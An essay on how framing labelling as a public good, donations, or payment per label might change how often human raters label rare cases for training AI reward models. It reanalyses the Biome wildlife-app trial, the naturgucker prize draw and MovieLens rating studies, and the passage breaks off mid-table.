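# Public-Good Framing, Payment per Label, and Which Rare Cases Human Raters Label

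## Preference labels, rare cases and the two ways of asking for them

A preference label is a person's judgment of which output of an AI model is better, or of how good a single output is. Companies and researchers collect these labels to train and evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who give the labels are raters, and a project's rater pool is all of its raters, paid or unpaid. Some projects ask for labels as a contribution to something everybody can use, while others pay a fixed sum for each label. The way of asking might change what people choose to label, especially how often they label unusual cases. This suspicion comes from a Japanese field experiment with the wildlife-recording app Biome, in which donations to charity seemed to increase reports of rare species, while cash increased reports overall. No known trial has tested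 this with raters of model outputs, so any answer for them has to be inferred from other settings.

### From a click to a trained model

Typically a rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, Lambert explains that raters compare answers because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces have a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An early one at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, so raters could not choose a tie. Many chatbots put only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. Before training, developers commonly reduce a comparison to a winner and a loser. The label is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the less wrong one wins, and the model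 can still learn from that.

In training, the developer uses the labels to fit a reward model, a program that scores an answer to a prompt. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The developer adjusts r to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Evaluation can use the labels directly. On Arena, a public website that has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into a ranking of models.

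### Where labels are sparse

A reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw, and it can go wrong on kinds of prompt that few raters have labelled. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors. Each error is the mismatch between the reward model's predicted probability that one answer beats the other and the real probability, and its weight is how often that comparison appears in the data. A kind of comparison that makes up 1% of the labels therefore gets 1% of the weight. This would be harmless with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every comparison, because the best fit would then be right wherever there were any data. In practice, data and flexibility are both limited, so a small gain on the other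 99% can outweigh a large error on the 1%.

The same researchers trained reward models on four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested them on general instruction-following prompts. Two of the datasets lean towards safety comparisons and covered the test cases poorly. Reward models trained on those two agreed with the test labels 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 78% and 82% for the others. Coverage can't fully explain these differences, since the dataset with the best coverage came second, and datasets from different sources differ in many other ways.

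Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that high accuracy on held-out labels can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of common prompts but only 50% of an unusual kind that makes up 2% of the test. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy on common prompts, so the failure is easy to miss.

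Something similar happens with languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models and other automatic judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. On safety prompts, one reward model put the two answers in the right order 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single pass mark for all languages, it let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Across the reward models, languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. The amount of web text in a language doesn't measure how many preference labels it has, so the study can't show that missing labels caused the higher scores.

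*RELIC* (2025) comes closer. It traces unreliable scores in India's less-resourced languages to preference datasets that consist mostly of larger languages, and it describes collecting enough labels in the smaller ones as prohibitively expensive. Well-chosen examples can also help. In Bodo, a language of north-east India, accuracy rose by about 13% when the researchers showed a reward model such examples from larger languages. The training method matters too. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) concerns minority groups of raters rather than unusual prompts, but its results are suggestive. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's score fell by 12% under one method and by less than 6% under another.

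*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that comprehensive coverage is too expensive to achieve. If so, every project has to consider which cases its labels cover.

### Counting labels on rare cases

A rare case is a kind of item that makes up a small part of the available items, under a definition the project fixes before collection starts. (An item is whatever the rater judges, usually a prompt with its answers.) If a project waited and then called "rare" whatever had ended up with few labels, an incentive that drew labels to a neglected kind would make that kind count as common, and the statistics wouldn't show that the incentive had worked. The definition also separates rarity from difficulty and importance. Many common prompts are hard to judge, such as a long piece of computer code, and some rare prompts matter to nobody.

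Volume is the number of labels collected. Composition is how they are spread over kinds of items, and the rare share is the fraction of all labels that fall on rare cases. Suppose an unpaid project has 1,000 labels, 50 of them on rare cases, so its rare share is 5%. It then starts paying raters and collects 4,000 labels, 80 of them on rare cases. The number of labels on rare cases has risen by 60%, but the rare share has fallen to 2%.

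Payment brought in more rare labels but lowered their share of the total. Going by the result of Pukdee and colleagues, the rare cases would have less than half their former weight in a reward model trained on all 4,000 labels. The project can fix this by discarding common labels at random until 1,520 remain. With the 80 rare labels, that makes a set of 1,600 with a rare share of 5% again, and more labels of both kinds than the project had at the start. But discarding labels can't supply rare ones that nobody gave, so the number of rare labels matters more for training than their share. A falling share is mostly a sign that the project spent money on labels it didn't need. An experiment needs to report both figures to show whether payment helped or hurt the rare cases.

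### Public goods and private assets

Economists call a good public when anyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with street lighting. Using a set of labels doesn't deplete it, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Whether the set is open to all depends on the licence and on whoever holds the file. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples from NVIDIA, is a public good because its licence lets anyone reuse it with credit. Labels that an AI company buys from a vendor usually stay private. Lambert reports that the default terms of such contracts often forbid open release, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A private label set may still improve a product that millions of people use, but the owner decides who benefits and at what price.

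Arena falls somewhere between the two. LMArena, the company behind it, tells visitors that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. It publishes the ranking and some of the data, and shares a percentage of the data with the companies whose models it tests. In *New Product*, LMArena announced a paid evaluation service built on the community's feedback and promised to keep key datasets public. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), that service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

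In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that 61.4% of Arena's data had gone to makers of proprietary models, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of the total. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. LMArena says it shows new and top-voted models more often so that the ranking settles quickly and visitors can compare the best systems. Either way, people who vote there for the common good contribute to it through the ranking, but the data from their votes serves it only partly.

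### Unpaid work, framing, donations and pay

People often confuse four arrangements. Unpaid work is just labelling without pay. A chatbot user who picks one of two draft answers may only want to get on with the task, with no thought of helping anyone else. Public-good framing tells raters that their labels feed a resource that benefits everyone, but doesn't change their pay. A donation incentive sends money to a charity for each item the rater completes. Payment per label gives the rater a fixed sum for each label, whatever the item.

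Arena shows how easily the two ways of asking can overlap. Its visitors get free use of leading models, which is a kind of reward for voting. LMArena writes that votes come from intrinsic motivation because there is "no payment or external incentive", and that this makes them high-quality, but it offers no comparison with paid votes.

A company can pay for labels and still use public-good framing, by publishing the labels and telling its raters that it does. A study that compares an unpaid public project with a paid private job changes both the message and the money, so researchers can't tell which made the difference. Past research is of little help because so much of it doesn't report pay. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology. The papers often left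 out compensation, and studies that evaluated models reported it less often than studies that built datasets.

Pay can also depend on the item, as with a rarity bonus, which is a higher payment for labels on rare cases. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that tests language models in many languages, has a similar-looking scheme, but it mostly rewards volume and, to a lesser extent, breadth. Its contributors supply exam questions, not preference labels, and choose between co-authorship and money. Those who choose money get $0.50 to $0.70 per question-and-answer pair, at a rate that rises with the number of pairs, plus a bonus of 5% of the total for covering up to two fields of knowledge or 10% for more than two. Someone who delivers 1,000 pairs gets $650 before the bonus, and going from two fields to three adds $32.50, the price of 50 more pairs. Further fields earn nothing extra, however scarce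 questions in them may be.

### Which items a rater picks

A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates the difference between framing and pay.

Suppose the rater has item choice: the freedom to pick, write or skip items, as opposed to working through an assigned queue. Arena's visitors have it, since they write their own prompts and need not vote, while many other rater pools do not. The rater labels item i when

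p + a·b(i) − c(i) > 0

In this expression, p is the pay for the label, a is the rater's concern for others, b(i) is the social value the rater sees in a label on item i, and c(i) is the effort of labeling it minus any enjoyment. c(i) can be negative, which may be part of why so many people vote on Arena without pay. Framing, if it works, raises a. The table gives the left-hand side for three items, and the rater labels an item when that value is positive.

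| | Common and easy (b = 1, c = 2) | Common and hard (b = 1, c = 6) | Rare (b = 10, c = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay, a = 0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −3 |
| No pay, a = 0.9 | −1.1 | −5.1 | +1 |
| Pay of 2.5 for every label, a = 0.5 | +1 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Pay of 6 for every label, a = 0.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Pay of 3.5 for the rare item only, a = 0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 |

With modest concern for others and no pay, the rater labels nothing. If the concern is stronger, the rater labels only the rare item. If the rater instead receives a small flat payment, they label only the easy item, and if the payment is large, they label all three.

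This happens because framing and pay rank the items differently. Without pay, a rater labels an item once a exceeds c/b, its effort per unit of social value. This ratio is 0.8 for the rare item, 2 for the easy one and 6 for the hard one. With a held at 0.5, a rater labels an item once pay exceeds c − a·b, the effort that concern for others doesn't already offset. That threshold is 1.5 for the easy item, 3 for the rare one and 5.5 for the hard one. Framing doesn't always favour the rare item. If judging it took 25 units of effort, its ratio would be 2.5, and raters would label the easy item first under framing too.

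A flat payment above 3 per label gets raters to label rare items, but the project also pays that rate for every easy label. In a pool of 980 easy items and 20 rare ones, paying 3.5 per label costs 3,500. Paying that rate only for the rare items costs 70, but someone has to know in advance which items are rare.

Framing depends on a different kind of knowledge, because raters have to know each label's social value, b. A rater reading a prompt usually doesn't know how many similar prompts have already been labeled. Suppose raters believe that their labels help everyone but can't tell the three items apart, so they assign each one the average social value, 4. With a = 0.9, framing then adds 3.6 to every item. That is enough for the easy item but too little for the other two, the same result as the small flat payment. In the pool with 20 rare items in 1,000, the average value is 1.18, and the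 same framing produces no extra labels.

The advantage also disappears if raters don't care how much good a label does. Economists distinguish pure altruism, a concern for the benefit others receive, from the satisfaction of having contributed, which may be the same for every label. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, compared the results of a large experiment on effort with forecasts by 208 experts. A sizeable share of the experts expected pure altruism, but the results did not support that prediction. The experiment measured how hard people worked, not which items they picked, but it is a reason to doubt the a·b(i) term in its current form.

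The model also assumes that a stays the same when payment is introduced. Crowding out occurs when payment reduces people's wish to contribute for its own sake or for others. In the model, a would fall, and the effect would be largest for rare items because a multiplies b, which is larger for them. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the motivation to label each common item by 0.1 and the rare one by 1, enough to undo the effect of the 3.5 payment. DellaVigna and Pope found no such effect on effort even with a very low piece rate. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) gives a theory of how payment can cause crowding out, in which a reward casts doubt on the motive for a good deed and so reduces what the deed adds to a person's reputation or self-respect. The toy model does not include reputation.

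A fixed donation d per item adds the same amount, a·d, to every item, so it should bring in the easy items first, as flat pay does. Yet in the Biome experiment, donations seemed to raise reports of rare species. If that finding holds, the donations must have done more than add a fixed amount of good to each report, perhaps by reminding people what the records were for.

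## What the citizen-science experiments found about rare species

Whether that finding holds depends on the details of one trial. Sasaki, Kubo and Kitano ran it with 830 users of the Biome app in autumn 2022 (*Prosocial and financial incentives for biodiversity conservation*, 2025). Users photograph wild plants and animals, and the app suggests the species and stores the time and place. Users choose what to photograph, so they are a reasonable proxy for raters who choose what to label. The effort differs, though, because finding a rare orchid may take a long walk, while a rater who writes prompts only has to think of an unusual prompt.

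### Twenty-five yen per species

The researchers recruited volunteers through an advertisement in the app and randomly divided them into three groups. The 275 users in the control group got only a request to take and post photos on weekdays in their spare time. The 273 users in the donation group got the same request, and the organisers promised to give 25 yen (about 18 US cents) to the protection of endangered species in Japan for each different species a user posted between Monday and Friday. The 282 users in the cash group could earn the same sum for themselves, as an Amazon gift certificate. Both incentives stopped at ten species a week, so a user could raise or earn at most 500 yen (about $3.50) over the two-week trial.

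This scheme differs slightly from payment per label because a second photo of the same species earned nothing. The cash group seems to have responded to this incentive for variety. In the second week, cash raised the number of different species by 1.8 per user but the number of photos by only 1.0, so people were posting fewer repeats.

Every group also had a rarity bonus, in the form of points, before the trial began. *Boosting biodiversity monitoring using smartphone-driven, rapidly accumulating community-sourced data* (Atsumi, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) describes Biome as partly a game in which users collect points and rise through levels, with more points for rare, endangered or invasive species. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a donation or a gift certificate to this bonus, and either incentive might have a different effect on a platform without one.

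### Effects on the number of photos

Sasaki and colleagues measured how much each group's weekday posting changed from its early-September average during the trial, then subtracted the control group's change. The subtraction is meant to remove the usual decline in posting as autumn sets in. The app classifies species as rare, less rare or invasive. The rare category includes endangered and near-endangered species and those with little information. The table gives the estimated effects per user per week, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, chance alone can easily produce an estimate smaller than twice its standard error.

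| | Donation, week 1 | Donation, week 2 | Cash, week 1 | Cash, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different species | +2.13 (1.60) | +0.88 (0.84) | +2.28 (0.98) | +1.82 (0.84) |
| All photos | +2.95 (2.13) | +0.24 (1.17) | +2.48 (1.13) | +0.98 (1.16) |
| Photos of rare species | +2.08 (1.25) | +0.82 (0.37) | +0.65 (0.44) | +0.22 (0.42) |
| Photos of less rare species | +0.86 (0.93) | −0.40 (0.91) | +1.50 (0.78) | +0.70 (0.91) |
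| Photos of invasive species | +0.02 (0.12) | −0.25 (0.25) | +0.25 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.25) |

Cash payments raised the number of different species posted by 57% in the first week and 52% in the second, compared with the level implied by the control group's trend. The increase occurred only on the weekdays when people could earn money, and posting didn't drop below normal on weekends or after the trial.

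The trial did not detect an effect of donations on the number of photos, but it did not rule one out. In the first week, the estimated effect on all photos was larger for donations than for cash, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.2 photos to a gain of 7.1. The usual summary, that donations left volume unchanged, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

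Donations had larger estimated effects on rare species than cash did, and the week 2 estimate for donations is more than twice its standard error. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that users already knew where rare species lived and that the donation gave them a reason to go there. A follow-up survey only weakly supports this. Among the 445 participants who reported their steps in the second week, the donation group averaged 6,643 steps a day, the control group 6,483 and the cash group 6,405. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the donation and control groups and advise caution.

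### From counts to shares

The paper concludes that donations increased the proportion of rare species, but its tables contain only counts. The proportions below are calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper. At the September baseline, users averaged 6.05 photos a week, of which 1.30 (22%) showed rare species. The other proportions come from adding the control group's changes, and then each incentive's effect, to these baseline counts.

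| | Control | Donation | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: rare photos out of all photos | 0.53 of 4.65 (11%) | 2.61 of 7.60 (34%) | 1.18 of 7.13 (17%) |
| Week 2: rare photos out of all photos | 0.52 of 5.00 (10%) | 1.34 of 5.24 (26%) | 0.73 of 5.97 (12%) |

The total number of photos is the right denominator because the three categories account for nearly all of them (5.98 of 6.05 at baseline). The number of different species is unsuitable because it excludes repeat photos, which the rare count may include.

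The control group's share of rare species fell by half between September and October. The cause is unknown, though the season is an obvious possibility. The donation group's share in the second week, 26%, was only slightly above the baseline, so donations seem to have done more to prevent a decline than to raise the share.

Rare species made up about 26% of the photos that cash added in the first week and 22% in the second, both well above their share in the control group, so cash did not push the rare share below the control group's in either week. In the first week, cash more than doubled photos of rare species and raised photos of less rare ones by 40%. The claim that cash mainly brings in common species is based on statistical significance. The first-week increases for less rare and invasive species were significant at the 10% and 5% levels, respectively, while the increase for rare species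 was not significant. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that cash affected the categories differently. By these estimates, either incentive would have helped a project that wanted more rare records.

The "rare" category was also fairly common, making up more than a fifth of all photos in September. In a set of preference labels, rare cases might make up only 1% or 2% of the items, and raters could find them much harder to target.

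### One user with 375 species

Sasaki and colleagues mention in a footnote that one user in the donation group posted 375 different species in the first week. The donation stopped at ten species, so the other 365 earned the charity nothing. The highest count in the cash group was 138.

One user with 375 species accounts for nearly all of the difference between the donation and control groups. The donation group's 273 users averaged 5.8 species, compared with 4.3 in the control group. Excluding that user, the donation group averaged 4.4.

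The paper doesn't report how many of those posts were of rare species, but the standard errors suggest a possible number. In a group of 273, one person who is x photos away from the rest adds about (x/273)² to the squared standard error of the group's average. After subtracting the control group's part, the squared standard error for rare photos is 1.246² − 0.304² = 1.46 in the first week and 0.371² − 0.281² = 0.06 in the second. If the rest of the group varied about as much in both weeks, one user could explain the difference of 1.40 by posting √1.40 × 273 ≈ 320 photos of rare species.

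The method can be checked on the number of different species, where the answer is known. It estimates that one user was about 366 above the rest, close to the actual 375. The same method gives an excess of 517 for all photos and 180 for less rare photos. The 320 for rare photos and the 180 for less rare ones add up to 500, close to the 517 for all photos, so the same user probably produced both excesses. If two different people had produced them, the figure for all photos would be about 370. These are inferences from published standard errors, and only the raw data could confirm them.

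If it is right, this user contributed about 1.2 of the 2.08 extra rare photos per person in the first week. Removing them would cut the effect of donations to about 0.9, close to the second week's 0.82. The donation group's rare share in the first week would fall from 34% to about 25%, still far above the control group's 11%. The second week's result doesn't depend on this user, and its standard errors show no sign of a similar outlier. But the first-week lead of donations over cash would nearly disappear, shrinking from 1.4 rare photos to about 0.25.

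Other findings in the paper probably reflect the same person. Among users with a moderate posting habit before the trial, donations seemed to add 3.4 species per user in the first week (standard error 3.2) but only 0.3 in the second (standard error 0.7). About 113 users in that group were assigned to donations, so 375 species from one person would raise their average by 3.3. The paper also reports that donations may have added 5.2 species per user among men, but more than half of that could come from this one man.

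Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such values probably occur by chance, but leave open that donations strongly affect a few people. Several hundred rare records would be useful to a conservation project whoever sent them, but the user may have done the same in any group. Biome lets people import old pictures from storage, and uploading an archive would produce the same pattern, though there is no evidence that this happened. If the same user had been randomly assigned to the cash group and had posted the same photos, the estimated first-week effect on rare species would have been twice as large for cash as for donations.

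### Twelve estimates and a missing comparison

Researchers can pre-register a trial by filing a public plan of what they will measure before it starts, which keeps them from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. The plan for the Biome trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Prosocial incentive versus financial incentive in biodiversity conservation* (2022), lists the number of species records and photos on weekdays and weekends, the number of steps, and mental health. None of these counts rare species separately. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not pre-register the analysis of species types and that it is secondary. They did use the app's own categories, which limited their freedom to define "rare" in a way that favored their results.

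That analysis estimates twelve effects, one for each combination of two incentives, two weeks and three kinds of species. Four are significant at the 10% level, and two of those at the 5% level. If neither incentive had any effect and the twelve estimates were independent, the chance of finding two or more at the 5% level would be about 12%. The strongest result for donations, in the second week, has a p-value of about 0.026, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in 38. A strict correction for twelve tests would require a p-value of 0.004 or lower. That correction is conservative for related outcomes like these, and the estimates for the two weeks agree in direction, but unplanned results with a p-value of 0.026 often fail to replicate.

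The paper also has no direct test of donations against cash for rare species. It tests each incentive against the control group, finds an effect for one and not for the other, and treats this as a contrast. Yet two estimates can fall on either side of a significance threshold while being quite close together. The published tables allow an approximate test. Both estimates subtract the same control group, so its variance, the square of its standard error, is in both and has to come out twice:

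SE² of the difference = SE² (donation) + SE² (cash) − 2 × SE² (control)

For the first week, the estimated difference between donations and cash is 2.084 − 0.654 = 1.43, and its standard error is √(1.246² + 0.444² − 2 × 0.304²) = 1.25. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 1.14. For the second week, the difference is 0.61, its standard error is 0.39, and the t-statistic is 1.55. Both estimates are higher for donations, but both t-statistics are below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the data do not establish that donations bring in more rare photos than cash does. If the true difference were as large as the second week's estimate, a trial would need more than three times as many users to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

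A smaller worry is that the control group averaged 6.5 photos a week in September and the donation group 5.3. Random assignment can easily produce such a gap, and subtracting it is right if it would have lasted. But the heaviest posters also cut back most in autumn. In the control group, those who had posted more than about ten species a week posted 14 fewer in the first week of the trial. If a few such people accounted for the control group's higher September average, the gap would have disappeared anyway, and this would look like a benefit of donations. The paper does not report each group's baseline for rare species. At the average rare share of 22%, the gap of 1.2 photos would include 0.25 rare ones, nearly a third of the estimated effect in the second week.

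Some photos recorded as rare species may be misidentified. When experts checked a sample of Biome records for Atsumi and colleagues, they confirmed the species in 95% of records of common species and 87% of records of rare ones, meaning species with at most ten records in the app. For rare insects, they confirmed 75%. These errors would have little effect on the trial's comparison if they were equally common in all three groups. But users thinking about endangered species may be more likely to pick a rare species from the app's list of suggestions, and the trial did not check for this.

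The researchers seem to have become more cautious. An earlier version, Sasaki, Kubo and Kitano's *Prosocial and Financial Incentives for Biodiversity Conservation* (2024), says in its abstract that donations "did change the contents of posts". The published abstract says that they "could influence" the content. Public accounts have been less careful. The University of Osaka's *How money or donations shape what we share about nature* (2025) states that donations led users to share a higher proportion of rarely submitted species. It also gives the incentive as 10 yen per post, while the paper gives it as 25 yen per different species. A one-page summary for policymakers, Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *ユーザー参加型の生物多様性データ収集を促すための施策（日本）*, repeats the 10 yen figure but presents the effect on rare species only as a possibility.

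### A donation is not a message

All three groups had the same public-good framing, so the effect on rare species, if real, was not an effect of that framing. The organisers told every participant that the project contributed to biodiversity conservation. They also gave everyone who finished a gift certificate worth 300 yen, so even the donation group received some pay. A rater who is told that their labels feed an open resource, with no donation attached, is in the position of Biome's control group, whose rare share fell from 22% to about 10%. Because every group had the framing, we can't tell from this trial whether the fall would have been steeper without it.

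Only the donation group's message mentioned protecting endangered species. It did so twice, and the organisers sent it three times, once before the trial and once at the start of each week. The cash group's message was about shopping at Amazon. Endangered species belong to the app's rare category, so the donation group got repeated hints about what to look for. In the previous section's toy model, a fixed donation adds the same amount to every item and shouldn't favour rare ones. A hint could easily favour them, by making users value a photo of an endangered species more or just by bringing such species to mind.

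Two more groups would have distinguished between these explanations. One could have raised money for an unrelated cause, such as a children's hospital, and the other could have received cash along with a sentence about endangered species. If the hint about endangered species caused the effect, the cash group would have posted more rare species and the hospital group would not. This matters for rater pools because telling raters which prompts are in short supply costs nothing, while donations cost as much per label as pay does.

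The paper contains one indirect test of whether concern for others drove the response. Before the trial, participants rated how much they had joined to help conservation and research, and how much for the gift certificate. If donations work by appealing to concern for others, they should have had a larger effect on participants who were more motivated by helping. The estimated effects in the first week were similar, at 2.2 additional species among these users and 2.0 among the rest. However, the standard errors, 2.6 and 1.2, are too large to rule out a sizeable difference, and the outcome is the number of all species, not just rare ones.

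The participants were also unusual in ways that might favour donations. They posted five or six photos a week at baseline, compared with about one for other users of the app, and they scored 3.9 out of 5 on a scale of attitudes to nature, on which a national sample had averaged 3.0. Paid raters may not be attached to a dataset in the way these participants were attached to nature.

### The German prize draw

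An earlier study, *Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings* (Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues, 2023), came closer to payment per label. It analysed a prize draw on naturgucker.de, a German website where volunteers record wildlife. Between 5 December 2020 and 7 January 2021, every sighting, whatever the species, counted as a ticket in a draw for binoculars worth about €1,800 and some smaller prizes. Unlike Biome's cash incentive, the draw had no cap and didn't require sightings of different species.

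The draw was not a randomized experiment, so the researchers compared naturgucker with iNaturalist, a similar platform without a draw, for the same places and days from November to February. They grouped the records around 495 weather stations. Outside the draw period, naturgucker had 8.67 more recordings per station and day than iNaturalist. During the draw it had 9.95 more, a 15% larger gap. Using naturgucker's data alone and adjusting for weather and working days, they also estimated about 10% more recordings during the draw on days with at least one recording. As a check, they assigned imaginary draws to random dates outside the real draw period, and only five in a thousand produced an effect as large.

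Almost all of the increase came from the most active tenth of volunteers, who supply more than 85% of the site's records. Their figure rose from 7.23 to 8.54, while everyone else's stayed at about 1.4. On Biome, the response to cash was clearest among moderately active users. The cap may explain the difference, since a reward that stops at ten species gives no extra incentive to someone who already posts 28 a week. In a rater pool, an apparent change in composition may be a change in the behaviour of a few heavy contributors, as the extreme case of the user with 375 species suggests.

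Diekert and colleagues also found that volunteers recorded fewer species during the draw, with the count falling from 144 to 130 in the comparison between the two platforms. Sasaki and colleagues take this as a sign that people may concentrate on particular species when they can win something. The drop also fits the prediction that flat pay leads people to label easy items first.

The evidence for that reading is weaker than it appears. The draw took place in midwinter, and the researchers compared it with the weeks before and after, when more species may have been present. Using iNaturalist as a comparison corrects for a seasonal decline only if both platforms lost the same number of species. If both lost the same percentage, the platform with more species would lose more of them, and the difference between the two would shrink even if the draw had no effect. For example, with invented starting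 numbers of 200 species on naturgucker and 50 on iNaturalist, a 10% seasonal fall on both would reduce the difference from 150 to 135, much like the fall in the study. The same flaw would make the rise in recordings look smaller than it was, so that finding is more reliable.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without the most common species. They write in the text that they removed the ten most recorded species, but in the table that they removed the most common 10%. The figure for the remaining species rose from 5.74 to 6.49, or 13%. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives a rise from 2.93 to 3.46, or 18%, for the most common species. The draw therefore shifted recording only slightly towards the most common species, and nearly 60% of the extra recordings were of other species. Those other species are not necessarily rare, however, and the study has no separate figure for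 rare species.

Some recordings may have been worth little. Possible duplicates more than doubled, but only from 0.04 to 0.11 per station per day. These were cases where one person recorded the same species at the same place on the same day. The researchers estimated that the prizes cost 39 cents per additional recording.

The Biome and naturgucker studies both found that a material reward increased the number of records, and neither found that it reduced the number of rare ones. On Biome, the estimated effect of cash on rare photos was positive in both weeks, and on naturgucker, people also recorded more of the less common species. If raters responded similarly, payment per label could lower the rare share somewhat while increasing the number of labels on rare cases, as in the 4,000-label example in the previous section. Donations would then be better only if they produced more rare labels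 for the same money, and the Biome trial was too small to establish that they do.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

No known study has repeated the Biome trial or tested its result on rare species with new users. The closest follow-up, *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025), has the same lead researcher. It randomly offered 808 smartphone users in the Tokyo and Osaka areas cash for walking, donations to charity for walking, a choice between the two, or nothing, for one week in February 2024. Cash added about 1,000 steps a day. Donations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was more precise than in the Biome trial. This strengthens the case that small donations do little to increase how much people contribute. The experiment could not test whether donations change which species people record, because it measured steps, which do not differ in kind as species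 do.

In a survey from the same project, 2,400 local officials and company employees of the kind who might plan health programmes greatly overestimated how much donations would increase walking, participation and people's willingness to help others. People evidently expect more from donations than they deliver, which is a reason to be careful with a finding as attractive as the one about rare species. The earlier studies the researchers reviewed also had mixed results. In one laboratory study, donations drew more effort than cash when the sums were small, as Biome's 25 yen was, but the advantage disappeared as the sums grew.

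Other citizen-science trials have varied the wording without involving payment. The closest in design to a test of public-good framing is *Framing impacts on citizen science data collection and participant outcomes* (2024), which describes a web project on the seasonal development of trees. Participants were randomly shown one of two framings and then did the same task. The study measured data quality and effects on participants, such as their trust in science, but did not address which items people choose. *Regulatory-focus based nudges to sustain citizen science reporting* reports a two-year randomised trial of in-app messages with 600 participants in a project that monitors invasive mosquitoes. The messages were intended to keep people reporting at all.

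The researchers could easily reduce the doubts about the Biome result by rerunning the analysis of rare species without the user who posted 375 different species in a week, testing donations directly against cash, and publishing each group's share of rare species at baseline. Outsiders can't do this because, although the program code is public, the data are confidential under an agreement with the company that runs the app.

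## The case that public-good framing draws effort to rare cases

Even if a reanalysis overturned the Biome result, we would still have reason to expect a similar one. A person who labels in order to help others has a reason to look for the label that helps most, and one more label on a rare case usually helps more than one more on a common case. Someone paid a fixed sum per label has no such reason. The argument's claim about people is much harder to support than its claim about the value of labels.

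### How much more a rare label helps

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about value. Suppose a reward model learns each kind of prompt separately, and its error on a kind shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels on that kind. If the kind makes up a share s of what users ask, it contributes s/√n to the error that users meet, and one more label reduces this by about s/(2n^1.5). In a project whose N labels simply follow use, n = sN, so the reduction is

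1 / (2 · √s · N^1.5)

which grows as s shrinks. If a common kind makes up 98% of use and a rare kind 2%, one more label on the rare kind does seven times as much good.

Raters who care about the benefit still shouldn't label only rare cases. Each new label makes the next one of the same kind less valuable, and in this example rare and common cases become equally worth labeling once about 7% of all labels are for the rare kind. The sevenfold advantage also shrinks if training on common prompts makes the reward model more accurate on rare ones, as seems to have happened when examples from larger Indian languages improved its accuracy in Bodo. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, regardless of who encounters it.

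The claim about people holds only if raters care how much good a label does and know which labels do the most. These assumptions are the two weak points of the item-choice model, and the closest evidence on both comes from film ratings.

### Rare films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a non-commercial website, run by a research group at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films and get recommendations based on the ratings of people with similar taste. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, explain why rating a little-rated film helps other members more than rating a popular one. The site already has plenty of data on popular films, and many members have seen them, so it can recommend them to few people. It could recommend a rare film to almost anyone, if it had enough ratings to work out who would like it. Rating a rare film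 also takes more effort, because members may have to look through many screens of titles to find one they have seen.

The researchers counted a film as rare if it had fewer than 250 ratings, at a time when *Pulp Fiction* had nearly 50,000. Such films were common in the catalogue, where more than a fifth of all titles had fewer than 40 ratings, but few of the site's members had seen them. In this respect, rare films are like prompts in Bodo, which few raters can read, and unlike odd prompts in plain English.

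In June 2005 the researchers recruited 398 active members and sent each a newsletter. The control group read some facts about their own ratings. A second group learned how many films they had rated compared with the median member who had joined at about the same time. A third group saw their "net benefit score" next to the average score. The score estimated what they got out of the site minus the time and effort they put in. Their newsletter listed rating popular films as a way to raise their own score, and rating rare films as a way to raise other people's.

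Comparison with the median raised ratings by members below it from 4.2 a month to 26.4, while similar members of the control group hardly changed. Chen and colleagues report how many of the extra ratings went to rare films for the net-benefit and control groups, but not for the members compared with the median. The table shows monthly averages per member before and after the newsletter. The rare shares are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

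| | Rare films rated | All films rated | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1.3 → 2.4 | 18.1 → 12.1 | 7% → 20% |
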